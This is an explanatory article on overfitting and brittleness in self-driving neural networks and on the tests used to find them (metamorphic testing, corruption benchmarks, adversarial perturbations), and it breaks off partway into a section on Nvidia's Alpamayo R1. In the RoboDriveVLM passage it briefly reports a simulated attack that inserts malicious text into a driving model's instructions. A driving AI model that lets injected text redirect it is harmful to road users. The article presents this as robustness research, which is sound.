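# Overfitting and brittleness in the neural networks of self-driving cars, and how safety assessments can test for them

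## What overfitting and brittleness mean in a self-driving car

Software controls a self-driving car's steering, braking and acceleration, and much of that software now consists of neural networks. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers train it on recorded or simulated examples of driving instead of writing rules for its behaviour. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right answers. A learned driving function is any part of the driving system whose behaviour comes from such training.

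A self-driving car's neural network is overfitted when it has learned patterns in its training examples that do not hold beyond them. It is brittle when it performs much worse after a change that a competent driver would handle. Overfitting is one cause of brittleness, but a network can also be brittle because its training never covered what it needs to handle a scene.

### The parts of a driving system

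Engineers usually divide driving into three tasks. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead, a red light or the edge of the lane. Prediction estimates where the cyclist and everyone else will be over the next few seconds. Planning sets the car's path and speed, which a control program then converts into steering and braking.

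In a modular system, separate programs do these jobs and pass on their results in a format chosen by engineers, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. Some of the programs may be networks and others hand-written code. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving plan. A tester can inspect a modular system's object list and find that a cyclist is missing. An end-to-end model may produce no such list, which makes it hard to tell from a bad plan whether the network missed the cyclist or misjudged her speed.

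The two labels can apply to the same system. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes an interview in which Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo said that "end-to-end" describes a way of training. This training sends the error in the final plan back through the whole network to correct every part of it, and it works just as well when the network has several distinct parts.

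### What the companies say they use

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began with many specialised programs, such as one to find pedestrians and another to read traffic lights. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move to fewer and larger models, and its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the parts of the system. A "sensor fusion encoder" quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their properties. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, works more slowly on unusual scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the car should turn round or take another route. A third part, the "world decoder", uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

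Waymo trains all three parts end to end, but the system also outputs objects and road features that engineers can inspect. A separate validation layer in the car checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path would break them or risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent, but it is also AI-based, and the world decoder produces signals for validating paths too, so an assessor would want evidence that the two do not fail together.

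Tesla has put more of the task into one network. In early 2024, a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets in the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, according to 42HOW's *End-to-End*, which cites Tesla's release notes. Highway driving followed at the end of September (Fortune, 2025). Tesla (2025) describes a camera-only design with networks trained on data from customers' cars. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, defends the end-to-end approach by arguing that a network can learn value judgments from human driving. For example, a driver might avoid a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane.

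The London company Wayve also trains a single network for the whole task, and says its system does not depend on high-definition maps or hand-coded rules (The Free Press Journal, *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers*, 2026). Nvidia, whose onboard computers can run Wayve's software, promotes the same approach under the name "AV 2.0". *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI* (Marks) contrasts large unified models with an earlier generation that used several networks mainly to improve perception.

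These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and each company has a commercial interest in them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar"; Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) adds that the standards Waymo wants would also favour Waymo. Understanding AI suggests that the differences are probably smaller than either camp admits, and notes a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram. The dispute matters little for finding brittleness, because all three companies rely on trained networks both to interpret the scene and to choose a path, and all of them have to show how those networks behave when the road differs from the recordings.

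### Training sets, test sets and two meanings of overfitting

Suppose a developer has 10,000 hours of recorded driving from one city and divides them into three sets. Only the training set is used to change the network's weights. The developer uses the validation set to make choices such as which of several versions to keep and when to stop training. The developer uses the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the network performs on recordings it has never processed. Each drive has to go entirely into one set. A camera takes many pictures a second, so if neighbouring pictures from one drive land in both the training set and the test set, the test contains near-copies of the training material and the score comes out too high.

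In the narrow sense, a neural network overfits when it memorises details of its training examples instead of learning the general pattern, such as what pedestrians look like. For example, an overfitted pedestrian detector might miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in its training set but 50 in 1,000 in the test set, even though both sets come from the same streets in the same months.

The broad sense concerns a detector that passes. Say it misses 10 in 1,000 in training and 12 in 1,000 in the test, a healthy result. Then the developer moves it to a second city, with different street lighting and darker winter clothing, and it misses 90. Writing *e* for the error rate, the two kinds of overfitting correspond to two different gaps:

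- narrow gap = *e*(test set) − *e*(training set)
- broad gap = *e*(new source) − *e*(test set)

The first detector has a narrow gap of 4.9 percentage points. The second has a narrow gap of 0.2 points and a broad gap of 7.8. (All these figures are invented.) Many statisticians use "overfitting" only for the first case and call the second a failure to generalise out of distribution. The two cases are related, though, because both detectors fitted something particular to their training data too closely. The first fitted the individual recordings and the second fitted the city they came from, perhaps through a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without causing it.

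For driving, the second meaning matters most. A properly separated test set exposes memorisation before the car goes on the road, but it cannot expose the broad gap because it shares the peculiarities of the training set. Lohn (2020) observes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers almost always draw the held-out data at random from the same samples as the training data, while some or many situations in real use will differ from both.

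A good score on familiar data may also be too low for safe driving. Lohn calculates that a system which classifies ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail only once in a thousand hours, the least strict level in the aviation standards he surveys. The least strict automotive level allows only a thousandth of that failure rate. The calculation counts every wrong image as a failure, which is too harsh for a car that follows an object across many images and with several sensors, but it does show that an accuracy of 99 per cent is little evidence of safety.

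The change of city in the example is a distribution shift, which is any difference between the training distribution and the situations the car meets in use. The training distribution is the range of situations the training data came from, and how often each one occurs. Wayve's cars met an obvious shift at the end of 2024, when the company began driving in San Francisco after years on London's roads. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that the software adapted quickly to driving on the other side of the road. Many shifts are harder to spot, such as a new camera on the same car, or a town with the same kinds of road users but five times as many cyclists.

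### Two forms of brittleness

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, says that brittleness occurs when an algorithm cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Lohn takes the word to imply that a system works very well within some bounds and breaks readily beyond them, and he doubts both claims. He argues that networks fail too often even on familiar data, and that their performance tends to decline gradually as the data become less familiar. The distinction matters because testers can measure a gradual decline in steps, from light rain to heavy, but may miss a sudden drop between two steps that both looked safe. The definition at the start measures the loss against a competent driver, which allows for either kind of decline and excludes conditions that no driver could handle.

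A neural network can be brittle when its input changes slightly. Cummings gives the examples of a traffic sign partly covered by a branch, which people read easily, and lane markings half covered by snow, and says computer vision could not interpret either. A network can also be brittle in a novel scene, where every object may be familiar but the combination is new. Cummings's example is a tractor-trailer that backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle. The truck's driver expected the shuttle to reverse out of the way, as a human driver would have done, and the two collided. The shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not drive backwards, so the crash is a better example of a novel scene than of a failure of learning. In 2021, Cummings thought that self-driving cars would be unable to handle such negotiation for the foreseeable future. Waymo has since added its vision-language model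 for rare and complex scenes, but testing is needed to show how much it helps.

The two forms need different tests. A small change to a scene usually leaves the right action the same, so a program can alter thousands of recordings and count how often the network's output goes wrong. A novel scene has no original to compare with, so someone must first decide what a good driver would have done.

Not every failure is brittleness. Take a car that hits a pedestrian at dusk:

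- If a camera had stopped sending pictures, the cause is a broken sensor. The network never received the information.
- If an engineer had written code that discards any object first detected less than a second ago, the cause is a wrong rule. Someone can find the line and correct it.
- If the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van five metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, no driver could have stopped. Under hard braking at 8 m/s² the car needs about 12 metres, even with no reaction time at all.
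- If the sensors worked, the written code was right and there was time to stop, but the network failed to recognise a person carrying a large sheet of plywood, the failure is brittleness.

The plywood in the last case is a triggering condition, which is a circumstance in the scene that makes the system behave hazardously even though no part of the system is broken. Real cases can be hard to classify. A camera facing a low sun may work exactly as specified and still produce a washed-out picture, in which case the choice of sensors is as much at fault as the network.

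### Where the car may drive, and who is watching

Developers limit how much variety a car meets by defining an operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they designed the system to work. Wayve's London service began in September 2026 with trips anywhere in the city except its airports, according to Wayve (2026). Tesla's Robotaxi keeps to zones within cities and mainly uses low-speed routes there, as UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports. The training distribution can differ from the operational design domain because it depends on what the developer happened to record or simulate. For example, a domain may include rain while the training data contain very little of it, and the developer may not notice that the system is brittle in rain.

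How much harm a brittle network does depends on whether a human is supervising the car. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of automation. Level 0 has no sustained automation, and at level 1 the car handles either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both, but the driver must supervise throughout. At level 3 the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over on request. A level 4 system needs no human driver within its operational design domain, and level 5 would have no such limits. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and "driverless" here means level 4 or above.

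Tesla offers both supervised and unsupervised driving. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised), which requires an attentive driver and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". It also lists unsupervised Robotaxi operations in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, and a service with safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wayve's London taxis have a supervisor behind the wheel. The operator briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration two days before the launch, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*.

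As that takeover shows, a human supervisor can keep a brittle system's error from causing a crash. Automotive safety standards rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether a driver can control it, and Lohn points out that a less reliable system can pass if a human is ready to take over. Without the human, the same error would be rated a greater hazard. Supervision also hides errors from crash counts, because a prompt takeover prevents the crash. Supervision protects people only while the supervisor pays attention, and Cummings describes deaths in which inattentive drivers did not realise that the car still needed their judgment.

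### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded driving, and its output does not affect its next input. If the model steers slightly towards the kerb, the tester notes the difference from what the recorded driver did, but the next picture still comes from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the model drives on a track or in a simulator, and its actions determine its next input. The same steering error now brings the car nearer the kerb, and the model has to recover from a position that may be rare in its training data. Small errors can compound in this way, and an open-loop score does not measure this effect.

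Waymo compares replayed recordings to stepping into a video in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. Some simulators combine replay with simulation, so the car moves freely while the other vehicles follow their recorded tracks and do not brake when it cuts in. Simulation can also produce scenes that are nearly impossible to record in quantity, such as the tornado and the elephant encounter that Waymo (2026) mentions. However, it introduces a new distribution shift between simulated and real sensor data.

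A regulator or a company's safety board can use test results of either kind as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned driving function, the argument has to cover situations missing from the training data as well as those the network has already handled.

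## Why a network that fits its data can fail just outside them

A high test score is strong evidence that a network will perform well, but only in driving conditions that resemble the test. Theory gives several reasons why its performance can drop just outside those conditions.

### What a test score guarantees

Suppose a developer tests a finished pedestrian detector on *n* independent examples from the training distribution, and nobody has used those examples to choose the network. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the true error rate can exceed the measured one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

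*e*(training distribution) ≤ *e*(test set) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

where δ is the risk, accepted in advance, that the test set happened to be too easy. For 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.0048. A detector that missed 1.2 per cent of pedestrians in the test would, with 99 per cent confidence, miss at most about 1.7 per cent of pedestrians from the same source. The result holds for any network, however large, and nobody needs to know how the network works.

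The formula holds only for independent examples, and neighbouring pictures from one drive are not independent. If the 100,000 examples came from 500 drives of equal length, the developer can safely count only 500 independent examples, and the margin grows from 0.5 to 6.8 percentage points.

The test also has to match the use. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the pedestrians the car meets are in situations that the training distribution does not contain. Then

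*e*(in use) = (1 − *q*) × *e*(familiar) + *q* × *e*(new)

The test measures only *e*(familiar), so *e*(new) could be anything from 0 to 1. With *q* = 0.02 and *e*(familiar) = 0.012, the overall error is between 1.2 per cent and 3.2 per cent, the upper figure being the case where the detector misses every pedestrian in the new situations.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Even if that distribution doesn't shift, a good aggregate score can hide failures on rare cases. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses every wheelchair user lowers its overall detection rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

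### Shortcuts

Training reduces a network's error on the training examples, and the network can use any feature that separates those examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the decision rules that fit a training set by how well they work on other data. Rules that are overfitted in the narrow sense fail on a test set from the same distribution. Shortcuts work on that test set but fail on systematically different data, and only the remaining rules work on both.

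In a toy experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned position instead of shape. Both position and shape distinguished stars from moons in the training pictures, so the network could not have determined from them which one the researchers intended it to use.

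A driving version needs only a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. Take a network that decides whether someone is in the road ahead, and suppose that the presence of a painted crossing gives the right answer in 97 per cent of the training pictures. A rule based on the shape of the body is right in 95 per cent, since darkness and parked cars hide some people. Training favours the crossing, and so does a test set from the same streets. In a town where people cross anywhere, the crossing might agree with the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, and a network that relied on it would be right only 60 per cent of the time as well. (The figures are invented, and a real network would mix the two cues.)

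Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind does not solve the problem, because large and varied datasets still contain systematic biases. The design of the network can remove a particular shortcut. They point out that a convolutional network could not have used the position of the stars, because it applies the same filters across the whole picture. Their paper mostly brings together older findings, including work on dataset bias and on animals that solved laboratory tasks using an unintended cue.

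The definition depends on someone saying what the intended rule is, which can be hard in driving because human drivers use context too, for instance when they slow down near a school. According to Geirhos and colleagues, missing context affects people much less than it affects networks. A tester can therefore remove the context and check whether the network still finds the object.

### Equal scores, different networks

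In the crossing example, the shortcut scored better than the intended rule. D'Amour and colleagues studied cases where the two rules score equally well, so test scores can't be used to choose between them. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many networks with about the same performance on held-out data.

Consider a planner that sets its braking from two signals, the closing speed to the car in front and the brightness of that car's brake lights:

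braking = *a* × (closing speed) + *b* × (brake lights)

Suppose that, after scaling, the two signals are always equal in the training data. Every pair with *a* + *b* = 1 then fits the data perfectly and gets a perfect test score. But if the car in front has broken brake lights, the second signal is 0 while the first is 1. A planner with *a* = 0.9 then brakes at 90% of the right strength, and one with *a* = 0.2 at 20%. The value of *a* depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

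D'Amour and colleagues showed the same effect in real networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. On the ordinary test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test hardly predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. A larger network with far more prior training averaged 55.5 per cent on the pixelated pictures, but its copies still differed much more there than on the ordinary test. Such heavy pixelation is extreme, but the researchers also trained ten eye-disease classifiers that were identical except for the seed, and their accuracy varied more on images from a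 camera type absent from the training data than on images from familiar types. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could have the same problem.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) also found large differences when they trained one driving model twelve times on the same ten hours of simulated driving. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, they reported that its success rate could change by up to 42 per cent depending on the random seed. They compared two copies in dense traffic and found that one had more collisions, while the other tended to stop without cause and run out of time. Some of the variation probably came from the simulator, which did not repeat its runs exactly.

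An assessment therefore applies only to the weights that the developer tested. If the developer retrains the network, even on the same data, the old results on unfamiliar scenes may no longer hold.

### Copying the driver's last action

Many driving networks learn by imitating human drivers. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict the driver's action from the sensor recordings. The network can learn a shortcut, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were just doing. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second, and the driver switches between accelerating, coasting and braking once every five seconds. A rule that repeats the last action is then right 49 times out of 50, or 98 per cent of the time, and is wrong only when the driver reacts to something. Once the network is driving, the rule repeats the network's own last action, so the car never begins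 to brake.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the problem with the example of a camera that can see the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking from the light, although the light is an effect of braking, and a network that cannot see the dashboard has to attend to the pedestrian instead. The second network has less information and drives better.

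Their formal account distinguishes the probability *p*(action | observation), which describes how actions and observations go together in the recordings, from *p*(action | do(observation)), which describes what the driver would do if an experimenter set the observation by hand. The two differ for the dashboard light because the previous moment influences both the light and the present action. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, a network has to learn the true causes of the driver's actions to get *p*(action | do(observation)) right.

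De Haan and colleagues cite as evidence driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions as an extra input predicted held-out human driving better than one that did not, with an error score of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269 and needing 2.9 interventions against 1.3. It also had more collisions, though these varied so much that the difference is less certain. Overfitting in the narrow sense cannot explain the worse driving, because the network with past positions did better on held-out recordings.

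Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault they call the inertia problem. In their recordings, a car that was standing still usually stayed still the next moment, so their network associated low speed with not accelerating and sometimes failed to start moving again. They trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network to work with any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset by querying an expert or by letting different versions drive. Later methods need less of this interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading cue, and its method learns entirely from recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) directs the network towards the relevant parts of the picture using records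 of where human demonstrators looked. All these methods need some information beyond the recorded pictures and actions, even if that is only a correct guess about which cue is misleading.

### How small errors compound

When a network trained to imitate a driver makes a mistake, the mistake also changes its next inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this can make the total error grow with the square of the drive's length.

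Suppose that a drive has *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for being off the road. Let *e* be the average probability per step that the clone chooses a different action from the human, measured in situations that the human reached. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. Until its first error, the clone has done exactly what the human would have done, so it is in the same situation and has paid the same cost.
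2. The chance that the first error comes at a given step is at most the error probability at that step. Added up over the drive, the chance of any error is at most *T* × *e*.
3. After an error, the clone may be in a situation that no human driver reached, where its training offers no guarantee. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at every step, and there are only *T* steps.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most (*T* × *e*) × *T* = *eT*².

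With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the clone has at most a 0.1 chance of making an error, and an error can affect at most 100 steps, so the bound on the expected number of affected steps is 10. If each error affected only one step and left the next situation unchanged, the expected number would be *eT* = 0.1, a hundred times less.

The figure of 10 is a worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems reach the bound, but the errors then have to come at the start of the drive. If they are spread evenly, the same reasoning gives about 5. At *T* = 1/*e* = 1,000 steps, the bound equals the highest possible cost, so for a car that makes ten decisions a second, it is uninformative for drives longer than 100 seconds.

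The bound also assumes that the car never recovers. Ross and colleagues derived a milder bound, *uTe*, where *e* is the error rate in the situations that the clone reaches and *u* is the most that one wrong action could add to the cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 3, this bound is 0.3 in the example. A slight drift on an empty straight road has a small *u*, and a late turn into a junction may have a large one. This agrees with the simulations in *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where most models corrected their drift on straight roads but often failed at turns.

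Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger to keep the error rate low in those situations. The clone drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the clone reaches, and the developer adds these examples to the training set and retrains the clone. Under the method's assumptions, the total error grows with *T* instead of *T*² wherever the expert can recover quickly from a mistake. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) proves that interactive training can still avoid the quadratic growth when the network cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly, provided that the set of behaviours the network can learn meets a further condition.

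### Small changes to every pixel

A network can also fail on a picture that looks the same to a person as one it handles correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* in 2014. Take a detector that multiplies the brightness *x* of each pixel by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

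If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is negative and down where it is positive, each change lowers the score. The total drop is ε × (|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|), or ε × *n* × *m*, where *m* is the average size of a weight.

For a grey picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, *n* is a million. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, each weight has a size of 0.001, and ε is 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Nobody would notice the change, but it lowers the score by 3.9. A score of +2, which the usual conversion turns into an 88 per cent probability of a pedestrian, would fall to −1.9, or 13 per cent.

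Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect is ε × *m* × √*n*, which is 0.004 here, a thousand times smaller. Ordinary sensor noise is therefore much less dangerous to this detector than a pattern calculated from its weights. This argument doesn't cover fog or low sun, which change many pixels together and by large amounts.

The argument partly applies to deep networks. Many of them use units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within a small region around each picture, and the slopes there take the place of the weights. A larger change crosses into regions with other slopes, so the formula is then only an approximation, and may be a poor one. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network with one trained layer and found that a small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one network,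 tripled its error. The same shift hardly affected another network that had done equally well in testing, because the harmful direction depended on random choices made before training.

Geirhos and colleagues describe later research that added a second explanation. It found that image datasets contain fine patterns, almost invisible to people, that help predict the right label. A network that uses these patterns has learned a shortcut, and someone who alters them can change its answer. If this is right, part of the network's sensitivity to small changes comes from the data, and networks trained on similar data may share it.

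### The long tail of rare situations

Codevilla and colleagues describe real driving as a few simple behaviours and a heavy tail of complex reactions to rare events. Because training reduces the average error, rare events have little influence on it. Failing on one picture in a million raises a network's error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points.

Collecting more driving increases the number of examples of each situation, but it may never reach the end of the tail. Suppose that whenever situations become ten times rarer, there are ten times as many kinds of them. After a fleet has recorded 100 million kilometres, the rarer part of the tail would look like this (all figures invented):

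| Each kind occurs once in | Number of kinds | Expected examples of each | Kinds with no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 million km | 10,000 | 10 | about 0 |
| 100 million km | 100,000 | 1 | about 37,000 |
| 1 billion km | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | about 905,000 |

The last column is based on the probability that a kind with *k* expected examples does not occur at all, which is about e^(−*k*), where e is about 2.718. The million kinds in the bottom row are each extremely rare, but together they produce one event every 1,000 kilometres, as does each of the other rows. A car would therefore meet a situation with no training example more than once per 1,000 kilometres on average. With a fleet ten times as large, the third row would have about ten examples of each kind. If the tail continues in the same way, the next row would contain ten million kinds, and the car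 would meet unfamiliar situations as often as before.

A developer can check whether real roads have such a tail by estimating the probability that the next unusual event will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The probability is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of events recorded. If a fleet has logged 2,000 unusual events and 300 of them are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 15 per cent. The estimate applies only to roads like those where the fleet drove, and it depends on how finely the developer divides the events into kinds.

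A network can sometimes handle a situation that was missing from its training data. If it has learned to avoid solid objects in general, it may stop for a sofa on the motorway even though its data included no sofas. Unfamiliar situations will keep coming up because of the long tail, and the network's response to them depends on what it learned from familiar ones.

### Why theory cannot supply a failure rate

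To turn any of these arguments into a failure rate, an assessor would need to know such things as what share of driving is new to the network, how often it errs in those conditions, how hard it is to recover from a mistake and which cues the network relies on. The theory provides none of these. The compounding bound gives only an upper limit, and because of underspecification, two networks with the same data and test score can have different failure rates.

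Assessors of ordinary software face a related difficulty, because the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures", according to the aviation standard DO-178C, which Lohn quotes. Engineers can measure how quickly a sensor wears out by testing many identical sensors. A trained network does not wear out, and it generally gives the same output for the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often the car meets inputs that the network gets wrong. That rate can change with the city, the season or a software update. Estimating it takes experiments in which someone changes the driving and counts the failures.

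## Altered recordings and altered roads: noise, fog and crafted patterns

The simplest experiment is to alter a recording and run the same network on the original and the altered version. Because everything else in the scene stays fixed, any difference between the two outputs comes from the alteration, provided the network always gives the same output for the same input. Testers can make foggy, dark and noisy versions of one clear-weather recording, so they don't need to record new drives.

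### Metamorphic testing

A tester who adds fog to a picture has no record of what a good driver would have done in that fog. Metamorphic testing gets round this by checking how two outputs relate to each other. *DeepRoad* (2018), an early paper on testing driving networks this way, explains the idea with a program that calculates sines. A tester may not know the sine of 0.7314, but does know that sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*), so a program that breaks this rule has a bug. In general, for a program *p*,

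*p*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*p*(*x*)) for every input *x*

where *f* is the change to the input and *g* is the change that should follow in the output. If *f* adds light fog to a picture, *g* might leave the steering angle as it was. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose a change that should leave the right action as it was, or alter it in a known way.
2. Apply the change to a recording.
3. Run the network on both versions and compare the outputs.
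4. Count a failure if the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

The tolerance is needed because a driver can take the same bend safely at slightly different steering angles. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, based theirs on the network's ordinary errors. They tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a competition run by the online school Udacity, all of which turned camera pictures into a steering angle. An altered picture counted as a failure if

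(human's angle − network's angle on the altered picture)² > λ × (network's mean squared error on the originals)

where λ is a number that the tester chooses. This version uses the human driver's recorded angle as the reference, on the assumption that the human would have steered the same way in rain or fog.

One of the networks, Chauffeur, had a mean squared error of 0.06. If that figure is on the paper's scale, where 1 stands for the maximum angle of 25 degrees, then λ = 5 gives a limit of 0.30, which corresponds to a steering error of 13.7 degrees. If the human drove straight on and the network steers 1 degree to the left on the clear picture but 16 degrees on the rainy one, the squared error is (16/25)² = 0.41 and the network fails. At 10 degrees, the squared error would be 0.16 and the network would pass. But a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and its front wheels held at 10 degrees turns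 in a circle with a radius of about 16 metres, and at 30 km/h it would leave its lane within a second.

The choice of λ also changes the result enormously. Across the three networks, Tian and colleagues counted these failures:

| λ | Failures in fog | Failures in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

At λ = 5, one network produced 4,112 of the 4,448 fog failures, and a different network produced 650 of the 741 rain failures. The researchers looked through all 6,339 failures at that setting, including those from simpler changes such as blur, and judged 130 to be false alarms. An assessor who receives a count like this should ask how the tester chose the tolerance. It would be better to base the tolerance on the steering error that takes the car out of its lane than on the network's own average error, which makes the test more lenient for a worse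 network.

The relation itself can also be wrong. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation in which the car's action should change: if day turns to night, the car should slow down. But another relation requires a car that is steering around an obstacle to keep the same steering when the tester adds more road users. A good driver would break that rule if one of the new road users stood where the car was about to go.

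Recent methods try to choose relations more carefully. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses an image generator to make changes within the operational design domain, such as adding snow while keeping the lane's direction and angle. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules. Three experts rated whether each relation matched its rule. AutoMT also checks that the altered picture shows the intended change. Without that check, a network could fail a test because the generator moved the lane markings when it added snow.

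### How corruption benchmarks keep score

A corruption benchmark applies a fixed set of alterations to a public dataset, usually at several strengths, so that researchers can compare networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern in 2019 with ImageNet-C, a collection of altered photographs for testing image classifiers. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for networks that plan a path. They took 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and simulated darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur at three strengths each. They altered the lidar data to match, except for darkness, which does not affect lidar.

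Their collision score compares each network with its own performance on clean data:

score = 100 × (collision rate on altered data ÷ collision rate on clean data) × (1 + share of invalid outputs)

A collision here means that the planned path overlaps another road user in the recording, so no car crashed. The last factor penalizes models that write their plans as text and sometimes produce something that is not a path.

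For UniAD, an end-to-end model that uses only cameras, motion blur raised the collision rate about ninefold, from 0.13 to 1.18 per cent, a score of 908. Its average path error less than doubled, from 0.66 to 1.18 metres, so a tester who looked only at path error would have underestimated the rise in collisions. The ninefold increase starts from a very small number, though. If the rate is a share of frames, 0.13 per cent of 5,689 is about 7 frames.

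Dividing by the clean rate can also make a poor network look good. OpenEMMA, which is built on a vision-language model, scored 93 under motion blur because its collision rate fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54 per cent. But its clean rate of 0.58 per cent was already more than four times UniAD's.

The penalty for invalid outputs is also weak, because it can at most double the score. When Liao and colleagues simulated an attacker inserting malicious text into the instructions that vision-language models receive, their own model, RoboDriveVLM, gave no valid path in 2,916 of the 5,689 frames. It still got a collision score of 101, almost the same as with no attack, because frames without a path are left out of the collision count. An assessor can avoid all these problems by asking for the clean rate, the altered rate and the number of invalid outputs separately.

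RoboDriveVLM, which combines cameras, lidar and radar, had a collision rate of 0.14 per cent on clean data and at most 0.25 per cent under the six sensor corruptions. The camera-only version went from 0.18 to at most 0.31 per cent. This suggests that extra sensors help, but Liao and colleagues designed both the model and the benchmark, and they rebuilt two of the competing models. Deleting words from the instructions raised the full model's collision rate to 0.63 per cent, more than any of the sensor corruptions did. A driving model that takes instructions in words can therefore be brittle to changes in those instructions as well as in the scene.

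### Noise and fog in front of Alpamayo R1

Alpamayo R1 is an Nvidia model that plans a path and writes a short reason for it, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. It uses camera pictures and the car's recent motion to produce 64 waypoints, the positions the car should reach at intervals of a tenth of a second. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who both work at Nvidia, tested the model on 1,996 recorded driving sequences with eight alterations.

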